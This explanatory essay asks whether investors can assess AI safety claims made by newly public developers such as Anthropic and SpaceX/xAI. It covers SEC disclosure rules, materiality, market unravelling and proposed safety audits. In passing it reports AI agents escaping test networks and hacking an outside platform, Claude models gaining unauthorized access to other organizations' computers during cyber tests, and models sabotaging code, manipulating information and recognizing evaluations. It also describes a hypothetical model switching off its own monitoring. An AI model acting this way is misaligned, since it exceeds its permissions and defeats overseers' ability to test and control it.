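# Whether investors can judge AI safety claims made by public companies

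## What public companies tell investors about AI safety

An AI safety claim is a company's statement about how likely its AI is to cause serious harm, or how well the company tests for and prevents that harm. For years, companies made these claims mostly to researchers, customers and governments. In 2026, two developers of advanced AI began selling shares to the public: SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok chatbot, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its filing. Investors need to judge whether safety claims are true because an accident, a lawsuit or a ban could cost them their money. Most of the information they have comes from the companies themselves. It is unclear whether investors can tell which claims are sound, and the answer depends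 partly on the documents in which companies make them.

### How a claim reaches an investor

A company selling shares to the US public for the first time files a registration statement, typically on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates what public companies tell investors. Most of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks. The company writes it with its lawyers and its underwriters, the investment banks that sell the shares. Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Regulation S-K governs the text and Regulation S-X the financial statements. The SEC says a company must also include any other information needed to keep its disclosures from misleading readers.

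SEC staff read the draft and send comments, but their review is limited. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on new listings explains that the staff look for conflicts with disclosure and accounting rules and for passages that are unclear or poorly explained. They do not judge whether the shares are a good investment or guarantee that the text is complete or accurate. The company and the others who prepared the text remain responsible for that. The staff publish their comment letters no sooner than 20 business days after they clear the filing, so people who bought Anthropic shares in the first weeks of trading could not yet read them.

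Once listed, the company files an annual report on Form 10-K and a shorter quarterly report on Form 10-Q. Management writes both, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify them. The SEC's guide *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q* says the agency does not vouch for their accuracy, though its staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years. The most important part of the 10-K for AI safety is the list of risk factors, which are things that could harm the company or its shares. According to the guide, companies in practice use this section to describe risks and not how they address them, so a reader can learn there that a model might misbehave but find nothing about what the company has done to prevent it.

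Public companies must report certain events on Form 8-K, in most cases within four business days. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* highlights items such as bankruptcies, loan defaults and changes of auditor, but none about a failed safety test or an AI system that acted outside its limits. Companies may use a catch-all item to report anything else they think important. If a director resigns over a disagreement about company policy, a listed company must describe the disagreement, but this rule does not cover researchers who resign. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported that a researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused it of acting irresponsibly. Anthropic was still private, but the rule on directors would not have covered that resignation even at a listed company.

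Companies also use the 8-K to file the press release with their quarterly results. Executives often discuss the results afterward on a conference call, known as an earnings call, and nobody outside the company checks what they say beforehand. Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") bars companies from giving important facts to market professionals before giving them to the public, and the general ban on deceiving investors covers spoken as well as written statements.

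System cards and risk reports originated outside securities law. A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a model, and a risk report gives the developer's judgement of the danger that remains. The developer writes both and largely decides whether an outsider reviews them. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which are plans for managing risk as models improve. They describe most such risk management as voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legally required. California enacted one such law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a framework and a report on each new frontier model, and bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Securities law can also apply to system cards, because the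 SEC's Rule 10b-5, its general prohibition of fraud in share trading, covers public statements outside filings if they are likely to influence people who trade the shares.

### Audited figures and unaudited sentences

The auditor's opinion in a prospectus covers the financial statements, but not the description of the business, the risk factors or anything about safety. An independent accountant examines the company's income, assets and cash flows and gives an opinion on whether the statements fairly present its position under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the common standards for US companies. At large companies the accountant also reports on internal controls, but only on the procedures meant to keep the reported financial figures accurate. A newly listed company of Anthropic's size has up to two years before this second report is required.

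The draft prospectus that Anthropic circulated to investors in September put the company's 2025 computing and cloud costs at $7.33 billion, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. An accountant can trace a figure like that to contracts and invoices. Anthropic also described its safety efforts as "resource-intensive", but Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found no amount to go with the phrase. An amount would have been of limited help because no accounting standard defines safety spending, so two companies could report the same number and mean quite different things by it.

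### Materiality

A company must disclose what the forms require and must not leave out a material fact if the omission would make its other statements misleading, but it need not publish everything it knows. The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) and extended the test to securities fraud in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, explains the test to jurors. A stated fact is material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor who is choosing whether to buy or sell. An omitted fact is material if a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. Jurors must decide based on the circumstances at the time of the statement or omission.

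Most of the harms that worry AI researchers have not happened, which makes the test harder to apply. For uncertain events, the Court in *Basic* adopted a balance between the event's probability and its magnitude in light of the company's activity as a whole (reprinted by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). Lawyers often multiply the two. A 1% chance of an accident that destroys a company worth $1.5 trillion is an expected loss of $15 billion, while a 1% chance of a $100 million fine is an expected loss of $1 million. An unlikely event can thus be material if it is large enough. But the commentary in NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* points out that the formula sets no threshold, and that jurors who know an event occurred may overrate how likely it looked beforehand. Researchers also don't agree, even roughly, on the probability of harm from AI. Wang and Soni report that Evan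 Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. Other researchers put it far lower.

The Ninth Circuit requires plaintiffs who complain about highly technical information to explain why investors would find one set of it meaningfully different from another. It has also held that information is not relevant to investors merely because a regulator wants healthcare providers to have it. Both rulings concerned medical companies, but plaintiffs disputing test scores in an AI system card would presumably have to give the same kind of explanation.

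### Four kinds of claim

Safety claims vary a good deal in how far an outsider could check them, even with unlimited patience.

Some safety claims are test results. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's researchers found increasingly autonomous models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and manipulating information in controlled tests. Another laboratory with access to the same models could repeat the work. Other claims describe safeguards. Anthropic's prospectus cites strict guardrails and "trusted access programs" meant to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A user can confirm that guardrails exist by triggering one, but it is much harder for outsiders to see how often they fail.

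Investors cannot verify a promise about future conduct when a company makes it, and can only wait to see whether the company keeps it. For example, Ma reported that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access.

Companies may also make an overall judgement that risk is low. In a pilot report on sabotage risk published in October 2025, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of its models acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Shareholders would most like to rely on this kind of claim, but it is the hardest to check because it depends on many separate test results, on assumptions about safeguards, and on how much weight the company's own staff gave to each.

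### What the seller knows

Information asymmetry means that a seller knows things about quality or risk that the buyer cannot see. George Akerlof worked out its consequences in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, where a "lemon" is a bad car. Suppose that cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and that any buyer would value a given car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car ought to change hands, but buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so there can be only one price.

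If the price is $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The cars on offer are then worth $5,000 on average to their owners and therefore $7,500 to buyers, who will not pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the best of the remaining cars leave the market and the average car is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price above zero, so nobody trades, although every trade would have left both sides better off. Akerlof also described institutions that counteract this problem in real markets, such as guarantees, brand names and professional licensing.

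A careful AI developer is like the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's model. If investors cannot distinguish its testing from a careless rival's, they have no reason to pay more for its shares because of that testing, and they see its safety spending only as a cost. The comparison is imperfect because Akerlof's owner knows how the car runs, while an AI developer knows more than investors about its models but does not know for certain how safe they are. Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus that models may be aware of its tests, and that this awareness "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

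Insiders still have a considerable advantage. A developer's staff work with models that nobody outside has seen, and they know which tests those models fail. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, held back a new model in the autumn of 2026 after the model did poorly in safety evaluations. Outsiders can suspect a problem from a delay like that, but they may get no hint of a poor result if the company releases the model anyway. Staff may also know of incidents before the public does. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that a swarm of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped their networks while looking for answers to a test and had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models. Shareholders have little chance of learning about such an incident until somebody announces it.

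The company also knows what share of its resources goes to safety. Anthropic said in September that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That is more information than shareholders usually get, but it covers a single week and gives safety's share of research computing rather than of total spending.

### Which developers are public

Four of the large AI developers have long had public shareholders: Microsoft since 1986, Amazon since 1997, Alphabet (then Google) since 2004 and Meta (then Facebook) since 2012. AI is one of several businesses at each company. SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and listed its shares that June.

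Anthropic is the first listed company whose main business is developing frontier models. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and it made the filing public on October 26. On November 18 it priced the shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. The sale of about 980 million shares raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, according to AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50*. The Tech Portal reports a further $26 billion from a private sale to six technology companies. It values Anthropic at the offer price at about $1.1 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, or $1.5 trillion including shares the company may yet have to issue. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19 at $111.50. The shares closed at $88.30 the next day, during a sharp fall across the market, according to International Business Times'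 *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals*.

OpenAI is still private. It announced in June that it had submitted a confidential S-1, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune* in September that it would not list in 2026, citing "everything happening with safety". By early December the company was working towards a listing in 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its safety claims still matter to public shareholders because Microsoft owns a stake in it. Alphabet owns about 13.7% of Anthropic and Amazon about 14.7%, so their shareholders also have an indirect interest in that company.

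There are three main views on whether these shareholders can judge developers' safety claims. Some people think securities law and market pressure already equip shareholders to do so. Others think shareholders could judge the claims if rules required companies to disclose specific facts and allow outside audits. A third group thinks shareholders are the wrong judges however much they learn, because they care about the value of their shares and much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on people who own none.

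## The case that existing law and markets are enough

One view is that shareholders can already judge safety claims because even dishonest companies have legal and financial reasons to disclose safety information. A company that hides a serious danger from investors can face lawsuits, and one that sells unsafe products can lose customers. A company with good safety results has a reason to publish them, because they should raise its share price. On this view, a special disclosure rule for AI would make filings longer without making them much more useful.

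### The rules that already apply

The materiality test covers every technology, so the SEC does not have to update it for each new one. Item 105 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe their material risks. These include risks from AI systems that a company provides or uses, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues explain in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, although no rule specifically required them to mention AI.

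The test can also cover harm to people who own no shares. Under what Allmendinger and colleagues call financial materiality, companies have to disclose only what matters to investors, because harm to others eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost revenue for the company. For example, if criminals used a developer's model to rob a bank, the developer might face all three.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 creates additional liability for prospectuses. It lets people who bought shares sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, generally without having to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gave Anthropic's underwriters a reason to question its claims before selling the shares. The SEC can also bring its own cases, and its enforcement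 director warned in October 2026 that it would do so where AI disclosures fall short, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026).

Anthropic's prospectus is probably the best example for this view. The company warned of existential risks to humanity even though no AI-specific rule required it to. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, called the warning unusual and said of it, "I haven't seen it yet", according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*. Still, a company can warn of a risk without indicating how likely it is, and the warning alone does not help investors compare Anthropic with a rival.

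### The SEC's decision not to write AI rules

The SEC has considered asking companies to disclose more. On December 4, 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend guidance on the "Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Operations" (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025).

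The committee wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee its deployment, and report on material uses of it, internally and in consumer products. Mondaq's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence* reports that the members found current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent" and cited figures showing that only 40% of S&P 500 companies provided AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed anything about board oversight. The 40% is hard to reconcile with the 72% that Allmendinger and colleagues give. The two counts come from different sources, and companies and researchers don't agree on what counts as AI, which was part of the committee's complaint.

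The recommendation was about how companies in every industry use AI. It did not cover the results of developers' safety tests, so shareholders in Anthropic or Alphabet would have learned little about safety even if the SEC had adopted all of it.

Atkins (2025) rejected the idea before the committee voted, telling members in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* that "investors can rely on our current principles-based rules". A principles-based rule sets a general standard, such as materiality, and leaves each company to work out what it must disclose, whereas a prescriptive rule lists the required disclosures. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets*, argued that if every new technology brought new disclosure requirements, the resulting "morass of information can do more to obscure than to illuminate".

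At a roundtable on AI in finance, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce asked how the agency could ensure that AI guidance and rules "do not quickly become outdated" (Peirce, 2025). This problem is especially serious for safety rules. A rule written in 2023 with a list of tests for chatbots would probably have missed the danger of agents breaking out of a test network, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, whereas the materiality test covers risks from both chatbots and agents.

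Atkins gives these speeches in his own name, but the agency has followed the same course. It has declined to adopt AI-specific disclosure rules and is now looking for existing requirements to cut. In January 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* ordered a full review of that regulation and cited a warning from *TSC Industries v. Northway* about burying shareholders in trivial information. Some commenters proposed a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit an item the regulation lists if it is not material. Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality And Shareholder Proposal Reform* reports that Atkins thought this approach might work, with market forces drawing out other information that investors want. The SEC has formally proposed several of its disclosure reforms, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) puts the final rules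 in early 2027. The law firm doubts that they will all survive a change of administration.

The SEC may yet adopt one AI-specific rule. President Trump has said that Atkins will soon make companies use the term "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). The SEC did not immediately give details. Such a rule would change what companies call their systems but give investors no more information about them.

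### Whether mandates produce boilerplate

Boilerplate is stock wording that would fit almost any company's filing. The best evidence that official guidance encourages it comes from cybersecurity. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found a link between what companies disclosed about cyber risk and whether they later suffered a breach. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to disclose cyber risks regardless of how exposed they were. The link weakened, so investors could learn less from the disclosures.

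This finding counts against broad guidance like the kind the committee recommended. It counts less against a rule that requires specific results, because a company can't copy test scores from a rival's filing the way it can copy a warning.

Companies also write boilerplate when nobody requires it. Allmendinger and colleagues describe AI risk disclosures as widespread but often generic, and companies wrote those disclosures under the general materiality standard. One reason is that warnings help protect a company in court. Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform* reports that Atkins asked whether the main purpose of risk factors is to convey what keeps managers up at night or to establish a defense against lawsuits. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Trump’s sheriff of Wall Street said in his address* (2026) quotes him as saying in October 2026 that "Eighty pages long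 for a risk factor section is crazy". Anthropic's section is about that long. The liability meant to keep companies honest thus also gives them a reason to warn of everything, which makes it hard for investors to pick out the risks that worry management most.

### Why safe companies might volunteer the facts

Atkins's remark about market forces depends on companies having a reason to publish more than the law requires. Economists have an explanation, which they call unravelling. Suppose five AI developers would be worth $100 billion, $90 billion, $80 billion, $70 billion and $60 billion if everyone knew how safe they were. Buyers know these five values but not which developer has which. Each developer can either prove its value at no cost or say nothing, and buyers price each silent developer at the average value of all the silent ones.

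If all five stay silent, each sells for $80 billion. The safest developer can gain $20 billion by proving that it is worth $100 billion, so it does. The average value of the other four is then $75 billion, which gives the next-safest developer a reason to prove its worth too.

| Developers still silent (value in $ billions) | Price of each silent developer | Gain to the safest of them from disclosing |
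|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 70, 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 90, 80, 70, 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 80, 70, 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 70, 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the end only the least safe developer stays silent, and buyers know exactly what it is worth. In Akerlof's used-car market, owners of good cars left because they had no way to prove their cars' quality. Good sellers in this model can prove theirs, which exposes the bad ones without a regulator. If the AI market worked like this, investors could treat a missing safety result as a bad one.

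The result depends on buyers being able to check the claims. Suppose they can't, and the developer worth $60 billion claims to be worth $100 billion. If buyers believe it, its price will be $40 billion more than it is worth. But every other developer can make the same claim, so all five do, and buyers learn to ignore it. Each developer's price returns to $80 billion, as if none had made a claim. The safest developer is then worth $20 billion more than its price, and the least safe $20 billion less.

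Companies' fear of punishment can partly replace investors' checking of safety claims. If a false claim brings in $40 billion and the penalty is $100 billion, lying pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 40%. With a penalty of $50 billion, the chance must be above 80% to make lying unprofitable. The case for relying on existing law therefore depends a good deal on how often courts and the SEC catch false safety claims and how much they make companies pay.

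Disclosure must also be cheap. If it costs $12 billion, the two safest developers still disclose, because they gain $20 billion and $15 billion, but the third would gain only $10 billion and stays silent. Buyers then price the remaining three at $70 billion each. If disclosure costs more than $20 billion, nobody discloses. Running and publishing a test costs far less than this, but publication can lead to large losses if it shows rivals how a model works, shows attackers where it is weak, or gives plaintiffs evidence for a lawsuit.

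The argument also assumes that each developer knows its own value. Suppose instead that there are ten developers, two at each value, and that only one of each pair knows how safe it is. Those that know they are worth $100 billion, $90 billion or $80 billion disclose. The five that don't know stay silent, as do the two that know they are worth $70 billion and $60 billion. Buyers cannot tell which silent developers are hiding something and which have nothing to report, so they value each at the average of the seven, about $76 billion. The developer that knows it is worth $60 billion therefore gains about $16 billion by staying silent.

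A defender of markets could reply that the uninformed developers have a reason to test themselves, since they can do it in private, disclose a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. At these prices a developer would gain between $8 billion and $9 billion on average, so a test that costs less than that would pay for itself. But this only works if some test is reliable, and reliable results are harder to get from models that recognize when they are being tested.

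Finally, buyers must understand what they read and notice what is missing. Suppose they value every silent developer at $80 billion, the average of the original five, and never lower that figure as the safer ones disclose. The two least safe developers then stay silent and sell for $10 billion and $20 billion more than they are worth.

Sellers usually have options between full disclosure and silence. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that they often publish favorable facts, delay or bury unfavorable ones, or make their products hard to compare. A developer can run ten safety tests and publish only the best three without lying. Investors should assume the worst about the other seven, but they can't if they don't know those tests exist. Healthier foods tend to carry voluntary nutrition labels while less healthy ones often don't, and mandatory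 labels change what people buy. If unravelling had already worked, shoppers would have assumed the worst about unlabeled products and learned little from mandatory labels.

### An experiment with AI of hidden quality

Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on whether people can use information about AI quality. They recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") were right 15% of the time. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time.

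Six groups of 50 people differed in how many of the ten systems were lemons (three, six or nine) and in whether they could see an accuracy score for each system. All good systems had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons. Another group of 30 had nine lemons and also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which was enough to identify the good one.

The partial information should help most when lemons are fairly common but don't dominate the pool. With six lemons in the pool, four good systems and two lemons have high scores, so picking from the high scorers gives a 67% chance of getting a good system, compared with 40% when picking at random. This turns an expected loss of 3 coins for each decision handed over into an expected gain of 3. With nine lemons, picking from the high scorers gives only a 25% chance, and people would do better to answer for themselves.

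People who saw no scores used AI too little when low-quality systems ("lemons") were rare and too much when they were common, and improved only slightly with practice. People who saw the scores mostly avoided the lemons and performed much better when three or six of the ten systems were lemons. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, but it shrank when there were nine. Those who saw everything still handed over only about 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than if they had handed over every decision.

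These results support Atkins's claim that more information does not reliably lead to better decisions. A short, incomplete label produced much of the benefit. But the researchers supplied the labels, and no seller could falsify or withhold one, so the experiment does not show that companies would volunteer honest information. Participants also learned immediately whether each answer was right, whereas shareholders may wait years to find out whether a safety claim was sound. Erlei and colleagues favor "enforceable yet lightweight disclosure rules", which is more than the SEC plans to adopt.

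### Customers, lenders and insurers

Business customers, like investors, have money at stake, and they worry about unreliable AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about AI's risks as a major barrier to adoption. It reports that, to keep up their sales, some providers have offered unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses. An indemnity makes the developer pay for some of the harm its product does, which gives it a reason to prevent that harm, though a customer with one may check the product less carefully.

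Lenders have reason to be even more cautious than shareholders. A lender earns only interest if a developer does well but can lose the whole loan if an accident bankrupts the company, so it should charge a dangerous developer a higher interest rate. However, it must first identify which developers are dangerous, which is about as hard for a lender as for a shareholder.

Tomei and colleagues use a standard formula to show how risk affects what an investment is worth:

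RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

In the formula RAV = E(X) − λσ(X), RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely returns might vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. Suppose two developers each have an expected return of 100, but the safer one has a standard deviation of 20 and the other has one of 40. If λ is 0.5, the safer developer is worth 90 and the other 80. If λ is 0.1, they are worth 98 and 96, so being safer adds only 2. Tomei and colleagues say that λ is low during periods of hype about AI, so markets may reward safety least when companies are building fastest. The expected return also leaves out harm to other people unless someone makes the company pay for it.

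One proposal is for markets to govern AI in four ways. Insurers can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Auditors can examine a company's practices and certify those that meet a standard. Large customers can write safety requirements into their purchasing rules (procurement standards). Investors can examine a company's risks before investing (due diligence).

Insurance has the clearest precedent. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, some owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Cyber insurers charge companies with weak security more or refuse to cover them. AI is harder to insure because insurers cannot easily see why a model fails, and because many companies rely on the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Tomei and colleagues suggest that catastrophe bonds,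 whose buyers lose money if a specified disaster occurs, could spread some of the largest losses. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus of a catastrophic AI incident that would be uninsurable, according to International Business Times.

Tomei and colleagues want markets to work alongside regulation, and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society. They think a strong insurance market still needs new law and better science. All four of their mechanisms also depend on standardized disclosure, because insurers cannot set fair premiums and investors cannot compare developers unless the developers report the same facts in the same way. The SEC has left each company to decide which of those facts are material.

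## The case for required and audited safety disclosure

Some people want to require safety disclosure, arguing that investors could judge safety claims if every developer had to report the same facts in the same form and outside auditors checked them. This would address two weaknesses in the unravelling argument. An audit would let buyers check a claim, and a rule naming the required tests would stop developers from publishing only their best results.

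### Four proposals

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. The SEC would first publish guidance on which AI events are material, such as a systemic model failure, a major outage or an important change to a model's guardrails. It would then add an AI item to Form 8-K, so that companies report serious incidents as they happen. It would also add a standing section to the 10-K on who oversees AI, how the company tests and monitors it, and which outside suppliers it depends on. Companies would label the main facts with machine-readable tags so that analysts could compare hundreds of filings at once.

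Under this plan, a company reports an incident when it affects the business. A lender would report a model that mispriced its loans, but not a change of model that made no difference to customers or results. That suits companies that use AI better than companies that build it. Suppose a developer finds in a private test that its new model tries to switch off its own monitoring. No customer has noticed and nobody has lost money, so the developer could reasonably decide not to file, even though this may be the most important thing it learned all year. Strauss and colleagues chose effects over capabilities because courts and investors already understand effects. They accept that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk.

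They also want to reverse parts of the JOBS Act of 2012, which in most cases lets a company have 2,000 shareholders, up from 500, before it must report publicly. Anthropic and xAI were private when this proposal appeared but now have public shareholders, so among the largest developers the proposal matters mainly for OpenAI.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, is more concerned with how companies run their safety work. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, Zhang describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers during cybersecurity tests run by an outside partner. Investigators traced the incidents to miscommunication between Anthropic and the partner, and to test environments that weren't set up and secured properly. In securities law, the Sarbanes-Oxley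 Act of 2002 already provides a method for catching organizational mistakes in accounting. Zhang would apply the same method to critical safety controls, with continuous oversight, regular independent audits, and regulators who investigate serious weaknesses.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, explains why companies may not report such mistakes voluntarily. Gadinis (2026) divides a company's self-government into writing rules, applying them to decisions, and monitoring how they worked. Gadinis thinks Anthropic does well on the first two but "remains exposed on monitoring". Insiders at Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX knew of trouble well before outsiders did, and companies often suppress a failure when they find one. An AI developer might also miss a failure altogether. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose visibility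 into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants companies to report harms that fall on people who own no shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) proposes that Anthropic file a Public Risk Statement in addition to its IPO prospectus. The statement would explain how people use the company's products, who might be harmed, who is responsible and how victims could seek compensation, according to UA.News' *Bhaskar Chakravorti urges Anthropic to file AI public risk statement*. It would also state who checks the AI's work, and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. Chakravorti compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks compiled with Oxfam, and found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and never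 mentioned the loss of workers' skills.

Chakravorti argues that shareholders need this information too, because they may end up paying for the harm. SafeRent, a tenant-screening service, agreed to pay $2.275 million to settle a discrimination case, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers over pirated books. Anthropic also has a legal reason to make similar disclosures. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public's interests as well as shareholders', and Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

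The proposals would give investors information at different times. Investors would learn from an 8-K item that something has gone wrong, and from a Public Risk Statement who might pay for it. An audit of controls can reveal a weak safeguard before anything goes wrong.

### How Sarbanes-Oxley works

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act relies on internal controls, such as a rule that the employee who approves a payment may not also send it. Under Section 404(a), managers assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting work, and publish their conclusion. Under Section 404(b), the company's independent auditor must separately evaluate those controls and attest to management's assessment, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* explains.

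Auditors test whether a control is designed to catch errors when everyone follows it, and whether people do follow it. If problems with the controls leave a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts would go uncaught, the company has a "material weakness". Managers must then disclose it and may not describe the company's controls as effective.

A company can report a material weakness in its financial controls even when its accounts are accurate. This is the method's main appeal for AI safety, since shareholders would want to learn about a weak safeguard before an accident happens.

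The SEC is trying to reduce these audits even for financial controls. In May 2026 it proposed requiring them only at companies whose publicly traded shares are worth at least $2 billion, up from $700 million for the largest category of company today, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. Newly listed companies of any size would be exempt for five years, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings*. Anthropic and SpaceX both listed in 2026, so under the proposal neither would need an auditor's opinion on its financial controls before its annual report for 2031.

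### An audit of one safety control

Anthropic's prospectus shows who can pause the release of a model. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should test whether that authority still holds when the company misses a revenue target. Investors can't test this from outside the company, but an auditor could.

As a control, a developer could require safety staff to run a fixed set of tests on each model before release, using the exact version that customers will get. An officer who does not report to the sales or product teams would then have to sign a statement that the results fall within the company's published limits. Only a committee of the board could grant an exception, and only in writing.

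The auditor first examines the control's design by following one release from the first test to the launch and asking each person involved what they did. The control might look sound on paper but fail under pressure if, for example, the officer's bonus depends on revenue or the chief executive can replace the officer immediately.

To test the operation, the auditor needs a list of every model released that year. The list should come from the company's server records, not from the safety team, because a release that bypassed the safety team would be missing from the team's list. For each release, the auditor checks that the tested and released versions have the same digital fingerprint, that the officer signed before the launch, and that staff ran every required test. The auditor should look most closely at releases in the last days of a poor quarter.

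Suppose nine releases pass. In two others, engineers retrained the model after the tests, so customers received a version that nobody had tested. In the remaining case the officer signed three days after the launch. To decide whether this is a material weakness, the auditor would need a safety version of the accounting definition, perhaps "a reasonable possibility that a model outside the company's own limits would reach customers before anyone noticed". Failures in a quarter of all releases would probably qualify, even if all three models turned out to be harmless. The company might then have to publish something like this:

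> As of December 31, the company had no effective control to ensure that it tested the final version of each model before release. It changed two of the year's twelve models after testing them and approved a third only after launch. The results of later tests of all three were within the company's limits. The company's systems now block the release of any untested version. The auditor has not yet tested this change.

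In a typical risk factor, the company would have warned only that its testing might prove inadequate. With this more specific statement, shareholders could compare the company with its rivals and check in the next annual report whether the fix had worked.

The same method would suit the incidents Zhang describes. A developer could require someone to try to reach the internet from inside each test environment before testing begins, and to record that the attempt failed. An auditor could read the records and repeat the attempt.

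An audit like this shows whether a company kept its own rule, but not whether the rule was strict enough. A developer with loose limits could more easily get a clean opinion than one with tight limits, and investors who saw only the opinions might prefer the wrong company. Disclosure rules would therefore have to standardize the limits, or at least make companies publish them.

### Safety records in mine owners' filings

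Mining provides the best evidence that putting safety facts in securities filings can change what companies do. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act by requiring listed mine owners to report serious safety citations, proposed penalties and deaths in their 10-Ks and 10-Qs. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the owner must also file an 8-K within four business days. Companies must report all of this whether or not it is material to investors.

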